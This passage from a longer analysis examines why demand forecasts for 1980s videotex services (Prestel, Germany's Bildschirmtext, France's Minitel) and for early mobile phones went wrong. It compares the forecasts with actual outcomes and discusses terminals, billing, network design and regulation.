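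### The theatre study and stated interest

Some of the evidence for these launches came from a large study in the early 1980s, which several companies paid for and kept private. *When Media Are New* reports that the researchers showed a theatre audience a simulation of banking and shopping from home. The audience was very enthusiastic, which led to forecasts that most consumers would readily subscribe. A number of large corporations used the results to develop and launch such services, but the public showed very little interest.

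The people in the theatre had seen the benefits but had not waited for pages to load, paid a monthly bill or given up the telephone and the television for an hour. Like the visitors who praised the Picturephone at the World's Fair, they were also judging a novelty, which Carey and Elton warn can raise both enthusiasm and use for several weeks.

People also tend to misjudge what they will do with a product they do not yet own. In a 1983 survey about the uses of home computers, reproduced by Baer, 53 percent of people interested in getting one named budgeting and home management, and 21 percent named games and entertainment. Among people who had bought one, the figures were 27 and 41 percent. The two groups were different people, so some of the gap may come from who buys early, but it suggests that those planning to buy overrated the practical uses.

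The Prestel trial was a much better test, because its volunteers lived with the service for months. It correctly showed that businesses wanted Prestel more than households did. But it would have been a poor basis for a sales forecast. A quarter of British households would have been several million homes, while fewer than 20,000 had Prestel in 1984. The volunteers had received free sets, and companies with a stake in the service had recruited them. A trial like this can show which customers are keener and what they dislike, but a company has to charge customers to learn how many will buy.

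Some online services made a similar mistake about price. Businesses paid around $100 an hour to search specialised databases, so the services expected consumers to consider $20 an hour a bargain. But the businesses needed particular facts for their work, and most households had no such need.

### Messages and published pages

Prestel's top ten information providers received more than half of all page views. Much of the other providers' content was available more cheaply in newspapers or free on teletext.

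Many Prestel users wanted to write to each other, but the service was slow to offer messaging. At the launch they could only fill in forms to ask a company about its products. About two years later they could send a few ready-made messages, such as one saying they would be late, but only to people on the same regional computer. A fuller service, Mailbox, followed in 1983, and Butler Cox counted it among Prestel's successes. Participants in the market trial had asked for messaging, but British Telecom had designed the service around pages by the time it had their answers.

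The American experience was similar. Electronic mail and chat were the most heavily used parts of Viewtron, which had begun as an electronic newspaper. On CompuServe, electronic mail was the largest use, at 25 percent of the total. Carey concluded from the trials and services of the 1980s that consumers consistently wanted to communicate with other people and organisations, while most services built to give them vast amounts of information failed.

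Messaging needs a critical mass of users, while a published page can be useful to a single subscriber, so a small videotex service was weakest at messaging, which its users valued most. America Online started in 1985 with online games and bulletin boards for personal computers and added a videotex service in 1991. It concentrated on communication, at first charged $9.95 a month for up to five hours, and sold to people who were already buying computers for other reasons. At its peak it had more than 30 million subscribers worldwide.

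## Germany's Bildschirmtext

West Germany's post office, the Deutsche Bundespost, opened a videotex service called Bildschirmtext, or Btx, in September 1983. Market researchers had forecast up to a million users within three years, but the service had fewer than 60,000 at the end of 1986 and did not pass a million until 1996. The Bundespost needed manufacturers and publishers to invest in the service, and they would do so only if they expected many users, so its optimistic forecasts served partly to persuade them.

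### The forecasts and who made them

In 1975 a newspaper article reported that Britain's videotex system worried the British press and would almost certainly spread to West Germany. *Choix techniques et dynamiques sociales dans l'introduction du vidéotex en Allemagne Fédérale* (Schneider, 1989) traces the Bundespost's interest to this article. The Bundespost bought the British prototype in 1976, and an official paper that year presented videotex as a way to increase telephone traffic.

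The postal minister demonstrated Btx at a Berlin trade show in 1977. Schönrich's history of the service, *Mit der Post in die Zukunft* (2021), reports that 98 percent of the people questioned there said they wanted to use it. Early in 1985, more than a year after the launch, the government estimated that private users made up at most 30 percent of some 20,000 subscribers, or about 6,000 people.

Field trials began in Berlin and Düsseldorf in 1980, with 4,000 households and 2,000 business users. In early summer 1981, while the trials were still running, the federal government decided to launch the service nationally. Schneider attributes the timing to pressure from terminal makers and information providers, many of whom had already invested heavily. In the Bundestag paper *Bildschirmtext und Datenschutz (II)* (1985), a reply to the Green party, the government explained that it had based its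 assumptions about demand on estimates of potential business and private use. Such estimates start from the people who could use a service, so they depend heavily on a guess about how many of them will want to. The government also reported that use in the Düsseldorf trial was no more than 30 minutes a week, but only in answer to a question about family life.

*The Dynamics of Videotex Development in Britain, France and Germany* (Schneider, Charon and colleagues, 1991) contains the most detailed forecasts but does not name the German forecasters. Schönrich attributes the forecast of a million within three years to market research firms.

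| Forecast | Outcome | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 subscribers in 1984 (made in 1981) | 21,329 | 19 |
| 1 million in 1985 (made in 1981) | 38,894 | 26 |
| 150,000 in 1984 (made in 1984) | 21,329 | 7 |
| 350,000 in 1985 (made in 1984) | 38,894 | 9 |
| Up to 1 million within three years of launch | 58,365 at the end of 1986 | 17 |
| 3.6 million in 1990 (made in 1984) | about 250,000 | 14 |

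The Bundespost expected several million subscribers in less than ten years. According to Schneider and colleagues, even the most pessimistic German forecast was a million subscribers within a short period. Technical problems delayed the full network until 1984. If the three-year forecast of a million is counted from then, the fairest comparison is with the 95,932 subscribers at the end of 1987, which makes the forecast about 10 times too high rather than 17.

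The 1984 forecasters were nearly right about the growth rate. Their figures for 1985 and 1990 imply growth of 59 percent a year, and the actual rate was about 45 percent. Most of their error came from the starting level, because their figure for 1985 was nine times too high.

The best-known attempt to apply a diffusion model to Btx, Hecheltjen's *Bildschirmtext-Prognosen* (1985), had a similar fault. It assumed a realistic speed of diffusion but about 20 million eventual users. The Bundespost then estimated that 20 million homes were about 80 percent of the country's total, so the forecast was close to universal use. Hecheltjen expected Btx to appeal to private households, but its users were mostly semi-professional. In the Bass model, an M that is ten times too large makes every year's forecast ten times too high, even when p and q are correct.

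### What grew after the launch

Schneider gives year-end figures for the first five years. The last row divides monthly calls by subscribers.

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 21,329 | 38,894 | 58,365 | 95,932 | 146,929 |
| Information providers | 3,099 | 4,043 | 3,528 | 3,419 | 3,360 |
| External computers | 37 | 151 | 218 | 256 | 305 |
| Pages on the central computer | 521,783 | 762,673 | 589,330 | 612,282 | 667,167 |
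| Calls per month | 282,729 | 517,067 | 1,064,825 | 2,144,150 | 3,153,435 |
| Calls per subscriber per month | 13 | 13 | 18 | 22 | 21 |

Subscribers increased about sevenfold in four years and calls elevenfold, so the average subscriber was using Btx more. The number of providers peaked in 1985 and then fell, and the central computer held fewer pages in 1988 than in 1985. But the number of external computers kept growing. These belonged to banks and other companies and connected to Btx from outside, and subscribers could use them to make payments and place orders as well as read pages.

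In *Four Essays on Telematics and Videotex*, Sebestyen and Maurer (1983) argued that videotex would reach its full potential only if it offered more than pages and simple messages. They counted 14 external computers in the German pilot, of which four belonged to banks, four to mail-order companies, three to computer manufacturers, two to travel companies and one to a videotex service office. One of the banks had more than 1,200 electronic customers, over a fifth of all participants in the trial.

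Btx lost money even as its use grew. The Bundespost spent several billion marks on the service, whose revenue in 1987 covered barely 11 percent of operating costs. Federal auditors put the annual deficit at more than 100 million marks.

### How the early choices compounded

Using the television as the terminal was sensible in the mid-1970s, when computer screens were expensive and most homes had a television. But while the Bundespost could influence telephone manufacturers because it was their main customer, it had no such influence over the dozen or so television manufacturers. A government commission on monopolies also opposed letting the Bundespost sell customers any terminal beyond their first telephone. Small television shops became the main sales outlets for Btx, although their staff had little training in it.

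The Bundespost next promoted a European display standard with much finer graphics than Prestel's. French officials objected that the extra quality was not worth its cost. The Bundespost expected a single chip, EUROM, to make decoders for the new standard cheap. Valvo, a subsidiary of the electronics company Philips, was to have the chip ready for the launch in autumn 1983, but it missed the date and was still struggling years later. The Bundespost and some terminal makers had assumed that rapid progress in microelectronics would solve the problem. The late change of standard also annoyed manufacturers, many of whom saw no reason to invest a second time.

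The central computers were late as well. SEL, the Bundespost's second-largest supplier, had been building a prototype since 1979, but the Bundespost ended the work in 1981 after spending 30 million marks. Fourteen companies then bid for the network, and IBM won with a much lower price. Its design needed fewer computers than SEL's because it kept the information in one central database and copied only parts of it to regional computers. The details of the display standard were still unsettled in 1982, so IBM had to change its specifications several times, and it had little time to build the system.

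IBM's design was also relatively closed, which made it expensive to connect other companies' machines. In 1983, linking a private computer to Btx cost at least a million marks. New providers therefore found it hardest to join the part of the system that subscribers found most useful, the external computers.

A dispute over media law, which arose partly from the choice of the television, added to these problems. After the Nazi dictatorship had controlled broadcasting centrally, the occupying powers gave control of it to the federal states, while the telephone network remained a federal matter. The states argued that a service on television screens was a mass medium and belonged to them. Newspaper publishers feared that classifying it this way would shut out private companies. The conflict turned a few modest trials into a three-year study, and the cost rose from an estimated 15 million marks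 to 100 million.

The states and the federal side settled the dispute in 1983 with a treaty that set rules on access, advertising, consumer protection and personal data. In Schneider's judgment, the treaty made Btx the most regulated videotex system in the world. The dispute also gave the Bundespost a reason to prefer central storage, because the states were less likely to gain control of a database that the Bundespost ran. Business associations also favoured central storage, arguing that small providers could not afford their own computers.

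Central storage encouraged the Bundespost to charge for pages, since it had storage costs to recover. Subscribers paid a standing charge, the cost of the call and a price for each page, which providers could set at up to 9.99 marks. Consumer rules made subscribers confirm each purchase, so they had to keep deciding whether a page was worth its price, which discouraged browsing. Schneider also argues that the page structure and the billing made it very hard to add the live messaging that did well in France. Schönrich notes that erotic services, which attracted bad press, did keep people connected for long periods.

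The Bundespost had a reason for each of these choices when it made them. By 1984, however, the terminals, database, prices and law were all based on the idea that households would read pages on their televisions, and they were locked in because changing one meant changing others.

### A forecast meant to come true

Schneider describes videotex as a chicken-and-egg problem in which users, service providers and terminal manufacturers each had reason to wait for the others. Users wanted plenty of services and other people to reach. Providers wanted enough users to justify the cost of building services. Manufacturers needed to produce terminals in large numbers to make them cheap, but people wouldn't buy that many until the price fell.

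In this situation, a forecast can affect sales by changing the price a manufacturer sets. Suppose a decoder chip costs 50 million marks to develop and 100 marks apiece to make. A manufacturer who expects to sell a million must charge 150 marks to break even, and one who expects to sell 50,000 must charge 1,100. If a million households would pay 150 marks but only 50,000 would pay 1,100, either expectation will prove correct, so someone who convinces the manufacturer to expect a million sales will have helped bring them about.

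Schneider and colleagues call this strategy the management of expectations and list two others. The operator can remove the cost of joining, as France did by giving away terminals, or it can start with customers who will pay a high price and move on to others as the service becomes more useful. In their account, the British and German post offices relied especially on managing expectations, so they needed optimistic forecasts. Schneider and colleagues also point out that forecasts were low in France, where the state was buying the terminals and had less need to persuade anyone.

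This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only three countries. The German forecasters may have believed their numbers. A survey in which 98 percent want the product, or a model that counts most households as future users, would produce the same figures even if nobody intended to persuade. Either way, the Social Democrats, then in opposition in the Bundestag, blamed the service's troubles in 1986 partly on wrong demand forecasts.

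The strategy worked on the information providers. By the end of 1984 more than 3,000 had joined, with only about six other subscribers for each. It did not work on most television manufacturers. Schneider doubts that companies as large as Grundig were unable to build an affordable decoder, and suggests that they found the forecasts unconvincing and waited for someone else to go first. Loewe, which built Btx televisions, was one of the few exceptions.

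The manufacturers' caution was reasonable. A publisher could begin with a few pages, but a manufacturer had to pay for mass production before it knew whether anyone would buy. A forecast left that risk with the manufacturer, while a firm order would have moved it to the Bundespost. French officials had recommended such an order, but in a 1985 interview Bundespost managers said that ordering 500,000 decoders would have drawn more criticism than they could have survived.

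Schneider and colleagues maintain that the failure does not prove the strategy unworkable, because the display standard and the closed network raised costs for reasons that had little to do with belief. They are partly right, since no amount of confidence could have produced the 150-mark decoder in the example without a working EUROM chip. But the strategy also depends on a million households buying at the low price, and the light use in the Düsseldorf trial was weak evidence that they would.

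The Bundespost later tested cheaper equipment on a small scale. In the Bundestag's *Unternehmenspolitik der Deutschen Bundespost* (1986), the government admitted that terminal prices had not fallen as some manufacturers had hoped, and announced the Multitel, an inexpensive terminal that combined a telephone with a Btx screen and could be rented. The Bundespost had also turned its marketing towards business users from 1985. Subscribers grew by 50 percent in 1986, 64 percent in 1987 and 53 percent in 1988. The Multitel may have helped in 1987, but subscriptions did not take off as the forecasts had assumed.

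The Bundespost also based its own planning on the forecasts it used to persuade others. It expected millions of subscribers and built an extensive network with very large databases, but much of the central capacity went unused. Even if optimism helped recruit partners, the Bundespost would have done better to size its equipment from a separate, more cautious estimate.

### From Btx to T-Online

Btx had about 250,000 subscribers at the end of 1990. Growth in the following years came mainly from personal computers, which could use the service with a decoder and did not tie up the family television. The Bundespost renamed the service Datex-J and aimed it more at private users. From 1995, under the name T-Online, it also offered internet access, and in 1996 it passed a million users. It had taken about 13 years from launch to reach a million, compared with a forecast of three. The old Btx service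 closed in 2001.

Schönrich describes Btx as a separate development that the internet replaced when Btx was at its most widespread, and rejects the common view that it was a failed technology. The subscriber figures partly support him, since they rose in every year for which there is a count. But the figure of one million subscribers for 1996 overstates demand for Btx, because some of them were paying for internet access, which the forecasters of the early 1980s had not described and the Bundespost had not designed.

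The forecasters were better at predicting what people would do online. Banking was popular in the trial, and the Bundespost's public Btx terminals stood mainly in banks because customers used online banking so often, according to an online exhibition on Google Arts & Culture. Tens of millions of Germans did eventually bank, shop and write to each other through computers, but mostly after 1995 and on machines they had bought for several purposes.

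Schneider goes further and argues that Germany might have had as many subscribers as France if the Bundespost had chosen a simple dedicated terminal and an open network. France had more than five million users by about 1990, so some form of videotex could reach several million people within ten years. But French households got their terminals free, so we can't tell from their number how many Germans would have paid. Forecasting how many people will subscribe to such a service partly means forecasting how much the government will spend on it.

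The forecasts were wrong about the form of the service and about ten years too early in predicting a million users. They also overestimated demand for the product the Bundespost sold. A forecaster in 1981 could not have known how quickly personal computers would spread, but could have stated that reaching a million users depended on a cheap decoder being available by the end of 1983. Anyone using the forecast would then have known to lower it when Valvo missed that date. In 1984 the forecasters did cut their figure for 1985 from a million to 350,000, but there were only about 21,000 subscribers at the end of 1984.

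## France's Minitel

France opened its videotex service, Télétel, to the public in 1983, the same year as Germany's Bildschirmtext. The telephone authority, the Direction Générale des Télécommunications (DGT), gave most users a free terminal, the Minitel, which had a small black-and-white screen and a keyboard. By 1993 about 6.5 million Minitels were in service, and no other country's videotex service came close. The French forecasts were nevertheless poor. In 1980 officials planned for 30 million terminals by 1992, about five times the actual number. Another forecast published that year was for a million subscribers in 1990, about a fifth of the actual number.

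### A telephone directory on a free terminal

In 1970 only about 15 percent of French homes had a telephone, against 87 percent in the United States, according to Mercurians' *Videotex, the Internet, and Innovation in France and the United States*. The DGT began rapidly expanding the network in the mid-1970s. It then wanted more calls to fill the new lines, and the growing number of subscribers made the printed directory hard to keep up to date.

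Resendem's *Quelques jalons concernant la naissance et le développement de la télématique*, a chronology of the project, dates the idea of replacing the printed telephone directory with an electronic one to January 1978, when Alain Bernard proposed it in a report for the DGT. The idea gave the DGT a reason to pay for the terminal. It already supplied a telephone and a directory with each subscription, so it could treat the Minitel as a substitute for the printed directory.

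In July 1980 the president and senior ministers considered installing 30 million terminals by 1992, at 4 million a year. They postponed the decision because the economic case needed more work and because regional newspapers, which feared losing advertising, opposed the scheme.

There was little evidence that people wanted an electronic directory. In a small test in Saint-Malo, searching it took three times as long as searching the printed book, according to a confidential DGT study that the newspaper Ouest-France published. In an April 1981 poll, three-quarters of telephone subscribers had little or no interest in an electronic directory. Later that month, five days before the first round of the presidential election, the manufacturer Telic-Alcatel won an order for 300,000 terminals at about 1,000 francs each.

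The Socialists won the election and made the terminal optional. They also put Jacques Dondoux, who had co-written an internal study questioning the directory plan, in charge of the DGT. Dondoux went ahead with the plan, region by region. Hart's *The Teletel/Minitel System in France* (1988) reported that the DGT had announced an end to printed directories, which would have pushed households towards the Minitel. But *Télétel un peu d'histoire* (1985), in the DGT's own *Revue française des télécommunications*, promised a printed directory to anyone who wanted one. The DGT is the better source on its own policy, so most households probably took the terminal by choice.

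The rollout began around Rennes, in Brittany, where the DGT planned to give away 10,000 terminals a month, according to Time's *A Terminal in Every Home?*. The electronic directory officially opened there in February 1983. In regions the directory had not yet reached, people could rent a Minitel, for 85 francs a month by 1985.

### One call, from dialling to payment

Revue française des télécommunications (1986) explains how a Minitel call worked. To reach the railway's service, SNCF, a user dialled 3615 on an ordinary telephone. The local exchange passed the call to a videotex access point, a gateway between the telephone network and a public data network called Transpac. When the access point answered with a high-pitched tone, the user pressed a key to connect the Minitel, saw a welcome page and typed SNCF.

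The access point then opened a route through Transpac to the railway's computer. It gathered the user's keystrokes into packets, small blocks of data that each carried a label identifying the call. The railway's computer sent back its welcome page. Packets from many calls could share one line, so a Transpac link carried about 90 times as many videotex sessions as a telephone channel. Distance therefore added little to the cost, and the DGT charged the same price from anywhere in France.

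The billing system, called Kiosque after the newsstand, opened in February 1984. In 1986 a user of 3615 paid 0.77 francs for every 45 seconds, at any time of day. A nine-minute session cost 9.24 francs, which the DGT added to the telephone bill without naming the service. The DGT paid five-eighths of this, about 5.78 francs, to the service provider and kept the rest. The provider paid a subscription to Transpac but did not have to send bills or chase debts.

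Users needed no subscription to Télétel and no password for most 3615 services, so they could try a new one at once and stay anonymous. The cost was split differently on two other numbers. On 3614, which banks used to let customers check their accounts, the user paid 0.77 francs every two minutes and the provider received nothing. On 3613, which served mostly businesses, the provider paid nearly the whole cost.

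The DGT's share of a 3615 call was 23.10 francs an hour, the same as it earned from a 3614 call at the full rate. It therefore made as much from an hour of chat as from an hour of banking, and its income depended on total traffic.

### How the forecasts turned out

The table compares the main French forecasts with the outcomes. The counts for 1990 and 1992 are midpoints between figures in the OECD's *France's Experience with the Minitel* (1998).

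| Forecast | Outcome | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A terminal would cost about $50 (1977) | about $140 at the end of 1985 | 0.4 |
| 60,000 subscribers in 1985 (made in 1980) | 1.2 to 1.3 million terminals | 0.05 |
| 1 million subscribers in 1990 (made in 1980) | about 5.5 million terminals | 0.2 |
| 30 million terminals by 1992 (plan of 1980) | about 6.2 million | 5 |
| 1.5 million terminals at the end of 1985 (made that September) | 1.2 to 1.3 million | 1.2 |
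| 2.5 million terminals at the end of 1986 | about 2.4 million | 1.0 |
| Income would repay the terminals in four to five years | about ten years for the whole investment | 0.4 to 0.5 |

The number of terminals rose from about 700,000 in April 1985 to 1.2 or 1.3 million at the end of the year. The OECD gives 1.9 million for October 1985, but this is probably an error, since the DGT had counted only a million on 1 September. The outcome for 1986 is a linear interpolation between the end of 1985 and the OECD's figure of 3.37 million for October 1987. If the 1987 figure was really a year-end count, the outcome for 1986 would be nearer 2.3 million. The projection was close in either case.

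The Ministère des PTT's *Bilan et perspectives* (May 1985) predicted that nearly 10 million French people would have the electronic directory in 1990. If that figure refers to terminals, it was about 1.8 times too high. If it refers to people, it was slightly low, because the OECD puts the number of users in 1993 at 14.5 million, more than two per terminal.

The short-term forecasts of 1985 and 1986 were accurate mainly because the DGT was predicting how many terminals it would itself buy and hand out. The 1980 forecasts depended on guessing whether the government would approve the scheme. A forecaster who thought approval unlikely could reasonably have expected 60,000 subscribers.

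The 1981 poll found little enthusiasm, but it predicted adoption surprisingly well. In 1995 about 22 percent of French homes had a Minitel, after a decade in which most could have had one for free. That is close to the quarter of subscribers who had expressed interest in the poll. The match may be partly luck, since the poll asked about a directory and people also took the terminal for other services. The poll was still a much better guide than the German trade-show survey, in which almost everyone wanted videotex. Bortzmeyer (2022) also notes in *Le Minitel*, a review of a history of the system, that only a minority of the population ever had one at home.

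Lemaire's *Le Minitel* puts the project's cost at about 20 billion francs, including 7 billion for some 7 million terminals. It also reports that France Télécom, as the DGT was called from 1988, said it recovered the investment in ten years. Hart had reported an official estimate that Télétel's revenue would take five years, later shortened to four, to pay for the terminals alone.

In 1989 a government inspector concluded that the project was not breaking even. The minister, Paul Quilès, replied that it had added about 5 billion francs to the economy in 1988. But this total included the revenue of the companies that made the terminals, much of which came from the DGT's own purchases, so it counted part of the project's cost as a benefit.

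### What people used it for

In 1982 and 1983, French experts widely believed that videotex would appeal mainly to professional users. Schneider and colleagues write that it took only a year to discover that the experts were wrong.

From July 1981 to the end of 1982, about 2,500 volunteer households in Vélizy and other places near Paris took part in a trial of Télétel. The organisers expected them to look up official information most often, but a third of the calls went to the newspapers' services, which offered news and games. In October 1981 the organisers added a message service, which users turned into a lively forum for making suggestions and meeting one another. The services were free, so the trial showed which ones people preferred but not what they would pay for.

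Live chat came from Strasbourg, where a regional newspaper ran a service called Gretel. According to the official version, its computer managers wrote chat software in November 1982 after watching an intruder move around inside their system. Other services built on the idea.

The DGT had reserved Kiosque for the press, to win over its strongest opponents, and some entrepreneurs printed sham newspapers to qualify. According to IEEE Spectrum's article *Minitel*, sex chat services then became the most profitable on the network. Their operators employed people, often young men posing as women, to keep customers online as long as possible, because Kiosque paid the services by the minute.

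Chat and personal advertisements accounted for about 2 million hours a month in 1987, nearly half of all consumer use. They never made up most of total use in the years for which the OECD gives a breakdown. In 1988 they accounted for 19 percent of time online, compared with 18 percent for the electronic directory and 27 percent for business services. The experts were therefore wrong about what would make Télétel popular with the public, but right that businesses would use it heavily.

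Hart instead attributes 40 percent of mid-1980s traffic to banking and financial data and 20 percent to news. Most of Hart's data came from a presentation at a manufacturer's sales meeting in the United States, where chat may not have been a selling point. The categories may also have been different.

Counting office terminals as professional use would also have been misleading, because some of the demand for chat evidently came from people at work. Monthly calls to 3615 fell by about a quarter between January and November 1987, from 70.6 million to 52 million, partly because companies blocked the number on their office terminals.

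The DGT also underestimated how heavily people would use the network. On 18 June 1985 Transpac failed. Calls had passed 2.5 million a day, and the exchanges came close to full load for the first time, which exposed software faults that engineers could not detect at lower traffic. The exchanges refused some calls and cut off others, and users added to the load by redialling. Hart notes that many people came home from work and tried to reach leisure services at the same time.

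The DGT restricted 3615 traffic and did not fully reopen the number until 12 July. It also raised the number of exchanges planned for year-end from 33 to 40. The DGT admitted in its magazine that traffic had grown faster than its most optimistic forecasts, although the number of terminals finished the year below forecast. Even a planner who knew exactly how many Minitels the DGT would install would have built too small a network.

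### Was it only the free terminal?

Schneider and colleagues explain the gap between the three European services by four differences.

| | France | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | free Minitel from the DGT | adapted television, bought or rented | adapted television; a compact terminal from 1986 |
| Architecture | providers' own computers, reached through Transpac | central Post Office computers; outside ones from 1982 | central database with costly links to outside computers |
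| Billing | by time, no subscription | subscription, time and page charges | subscription and page charges |
| Regulation | specific rules, applied liberally | no specific rules | specific and restrictive rules |

French regulation was fairly liberal. From 1984 a new service needed approval, but received it automatically if the authorities did not object within two months. The architecture also meant that starting a service could cost as little as 100,000 francs, a small fraction of the price of linking a computer to Bildschirmtext. By 1989 France had more than 12,000 services.

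Free terminals explain much of the gap in user numbers. In 1987 the average Minitel was online for about 20 minutes a week, not counting the directory, which is similar to the light use in Germany's Düsseldorf trial. So French households with a Minitel were not unusually keen on videotex. Many people would accept a free device that they used so little, but few would have paid hundreds of pounds or marks for it.

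The subsidy does not fully explain Minitel's success, though. Cheap equipment had not been enough for Britain's Homelink. In France, Kiosque's revenue rose from about 10 million francs in the first two months of 1985 to more than 80 million in the last two, while the number of terminals only about doubled. Revenue per terminal therefore rose from roughly 17 francs to nearly 70. Some of that rise came from chat becoming more attractive as terminals spread, but people also needed something to pay for, which Kiosque and the growing choice of services gave them.

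Another test is to count only the French users who paid for their terminals. At the end of 1985 people and companies were renting 158,000 Minitels, four times the number of Bildschirmtext subscribers. This comparison favours the French service, because the free terminals had attracted the providers whose services these customers used, and some customers were renting a better model in places where the basic one was free. But the usual rent of 85 francs a month covered the price of a basic terminal in about a year, so the DGT could have supplied cheap terminals without giving them away. A British or German operator with a cheap rented terminal, time billing and an open network would probably have had several times as many users as it did, though not the millions that France had.

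### Could other countries have copied France?

Schneider and colleagues doubt that other countries could have followed France, because its choices depended on conditions they lacked. The DGT had gained great prestige by modernising the telephone network, had no competitors, and dealt with manufacturers who were used to government orders. It was also reluctant to rely on television sets, since that would have meant cooperating with its rival, the broadcasting agency. The British government opened telecommunications to competition from 1981, and Germany's Bundespost feared the political reaction to a large order for terminals.

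The OECD adds that the DGT could pay for the Minitel out of telephone revenue because no competitor could undercut its telephone prices. This strongly suggests that neither neighbour could have given away millions of terminals. It is a weaker reason for not copying the open network and simple billing, which needed no such subsidy.

Germany also had a warning before it launched its own service, Bildschirmtext. In 1982 Roy Bright, a Télétel manager, wrote a paper for a congress on Bildschirmtext that listed the lessons of Prestel, the British service he had earlier worked on. Mass-market users were reluctant to pay much of the cost, television makers would not commit to a small market, and a central system could not adapt to different providers. The Bundespost still went ahead with television sets and a central database the following year. By then it had already awarded the main contract, so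 acting on Bright's advice would have meant another long delay.

The French scheme was not inevitable either. The first big order came days before an election that brought its critics to power, and Dondoux could have stopped at 300,000 terminals. A forecaster in 1980 would have been right to give a substantial probability to the scheme ending there.

### Did Minitel delay the Internet in France?

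In August 1997 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin warned that Minitel could hinder the development of newer information technology. France was late to adopt the Internet. A France Télécom marketing study, *Lessons learned from Minitel for the Internet*, counted about 1.1 million Internet users there in May 1997, against 14.5 million Minitel users. An undated issue of the French newsletter RT Flash, from about that time, reported 1.5 million people online and an Internet presence a third of that in England or Germany.

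Most households needed a personal computer to get online, and few French homes had one.

| Country | Homes with a personal computer, 1995 |
|---|---|
| United States | 25.5% |
| Germany | 25.0% |
| Belgium | 21.0% |
| United Kingdom | 20.8% |
| France | 14.3% |
| Italy | 14.0% |
| Spain | 12.0% |

Home computer ownership in France had been closer to the American level in 1990, at 11 percent against 15. France fell further behind while Minitel use was at its height, which would make sense if people with a Minitel saw less need for a computer. But Italy and Spain had no comparable service and even lower ownership, so low ownership can have other causes.

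Minitel could have slowed the Internet's spread in France, partly because it already met many of the needs that drew people online elsewhere. In 1994, 1.2 million French households bought something through Minitel, while only 800,000 American households did so over the Internet. *Technological national learning in France* argues that this early lead in electronic commerce held the Internet back, and rejects the common view that France Télécom's monopoly was to blame.

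Service providers also had a reason to stay with Minitel, because Kiosque brought them a dependable income and few early websites had an equally simple way to charge. The head of their trade association told the OECD that most wanted to keep Kiosque. France Télécom was earning about 3 billion francs a year from it, and in the late 1990s the company was developing a new terminal that would connect to both Minitel services and the Internet.

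This is a form of lock-in, caused more by billing than by the terminals, which cost little and were easy to stop using. Kiosque required all traffic to pass through the central network, so providers' computers could not connect directly to one another as they could on the Internet. Charging by the minute also rewarded slow services, because faster pages brought in less revenue.

Brousseau and Kraemer (2002), in *Globalization and E-commerce*, treat Minitel as only part of the explanation for France's lag in Internet use. Households had little money to spend on new technology before 1998, Internet access was scarce and expensive until about 1997, and government and business were busy opening the economy to competition. They also found that France was further behind in home use than in professional use. If Minitel had been the main cause, businesses should have lagged more, since about 80 percent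 of them used it and only about a fifth of homes had one.

Brousseau and Kraemer date the start of France's catch-up to 1999 and 2000, when Minitel was still widely used. This evidence fits a delay of a few years in home internet use, with Minitel as one of several causes, better than it fits a long delay.

Minitel declined slowly. Télétel traffic, not counting the directory, peaked at about 90 million hours in 1993. In 2000 it was still 65 million, and 5.1 million terminals remained, according to an official answer in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. By mid-2001 about 3.2 million personal computers could reach Minitel services. Many people had therefore bought a computer without giving up Minitel. Bortzmeyer thinks France should have begun closing the service in the early 1990s. The access points shut down in 2012, nearly 30 years after the service opened.

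## Mobile phones and satellite phones

According to a well-known story, the consulting firm McKinsey told AT&T in the early 1980s that only 900,000 mobile phones would be in use by 2000. The United States alone had about 109 million users that year. In the 1990s, Motorola and other investors overestimated demand for Iridium, a satellite phone service. Analysts in 1998 expected 30 million people to use satellite phones by 2006, about 60 times the actual number. Both errors came largely from underestimating how far ordinary mobile networks would spread and how cheap they would become.

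### Where the 900,000 figure came from

None of the usual accounts reproduces the McKinsey study, and they differ on who made the forecast and what it covered. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion* (August 1993) mentions an unnamed consultant who predicted 900,000 subscribers "nationwide". In the mid-1990s, Sheth and Sisodia gave the same number for the United States but attributed it to Bell Labs. An analyst quoted in The Washington Post in 2000 also attributed the forecast to AT&T's own researchers, but gave the figure as no more than a million.

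Other versions attribute the forecast to McKinsey. *When Media Are New* calls the figure McKinsey's "reported" forecast. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* dates it to 1980 and applies it to the United States, while Noam's *Research Demands on Demand Research* dates it to 1981 and applies it to the whole world.

*McCaw/AT&T History*, a company history from the early 2000s, gives the most specific lead. It reports that in 1981 the cable television operator Craig McCaw came across a projection that AT&T had filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator. The projection was for 900,000 American subscribers by the start of the next century. If that is right, AT&T was using the figure by 1981, whoever produced it. A consultant may have supplied AT&T with the number, which would reconcile most of the accounts. The forecast is less likely to have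 been worldwide, since the filing and both accounts from the 1990s refer to the United States.

The FCC's count of 109 million American users in 2000 gives an error ratio of 0.008, so the forecast was about 120 times too low. If the forecast instead covered the world, and Noam is right that almost a billion phones were in use, the ratio is about 0.001. Noam's total may be somewhat high, but a total a quarter smaller would give nearly the same ratio.

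Others in the industry were just as pessimistic. In 1980 Motorola projected 207,399 phones in ten large American markets in 2000, according to Time's *In 1980, Motorola Had No Idea Where the Phone Market Would Be*. It is unclear whether Motorola meant users or sales. If it meant users, and those markets had a quarter of the country's mobile phone users in 2000, the projection was about 130 times too low.

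By 1983 AT&T was more optimistic. Time's *Why So Many Are Going Beep!*, written shortly before commercial service began in Chicago that autumn, reported that AT&T expected to build systems in 35 cities and sign up 1.5 million customers by 1990. AT&T could not also have believed then that the whole country would have only 900,000 subscribers in 2000.

AT&T lost its cellular licences in 1984, when the government broke up the company and the regional telephone companies took them over. This weakens the claim that the forecast drove AT&T out of the business. The forecast may have made AT&T more willing to give up the licences, as the Los Angeles Times suggests, but there is no direct evidence of that.

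| Forecast | Made | Outcome | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 US subscribers by 2000 | about 1981 | 109 million | 0.008 |
| Up to 3 million US mobile phones by 1990 | 1983 | about 5 million | 0.6 |
| Nearly 1 million US subscribers by 1990 | 1984 | about 5 million | 0.2 |
| 40 million US subscribers by the end of the 1990s | early 1990s | 86 million | 0.5 |

Tech Monitor reported that the industry's trade association forecast 3 million and the telephone company GTE forecast 40 million. *Mobile Misperceptions*, a law journal article about mobile contracts, gives the outcome for 1990, and the White House's *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology* gives the outcome for the end of 1999.

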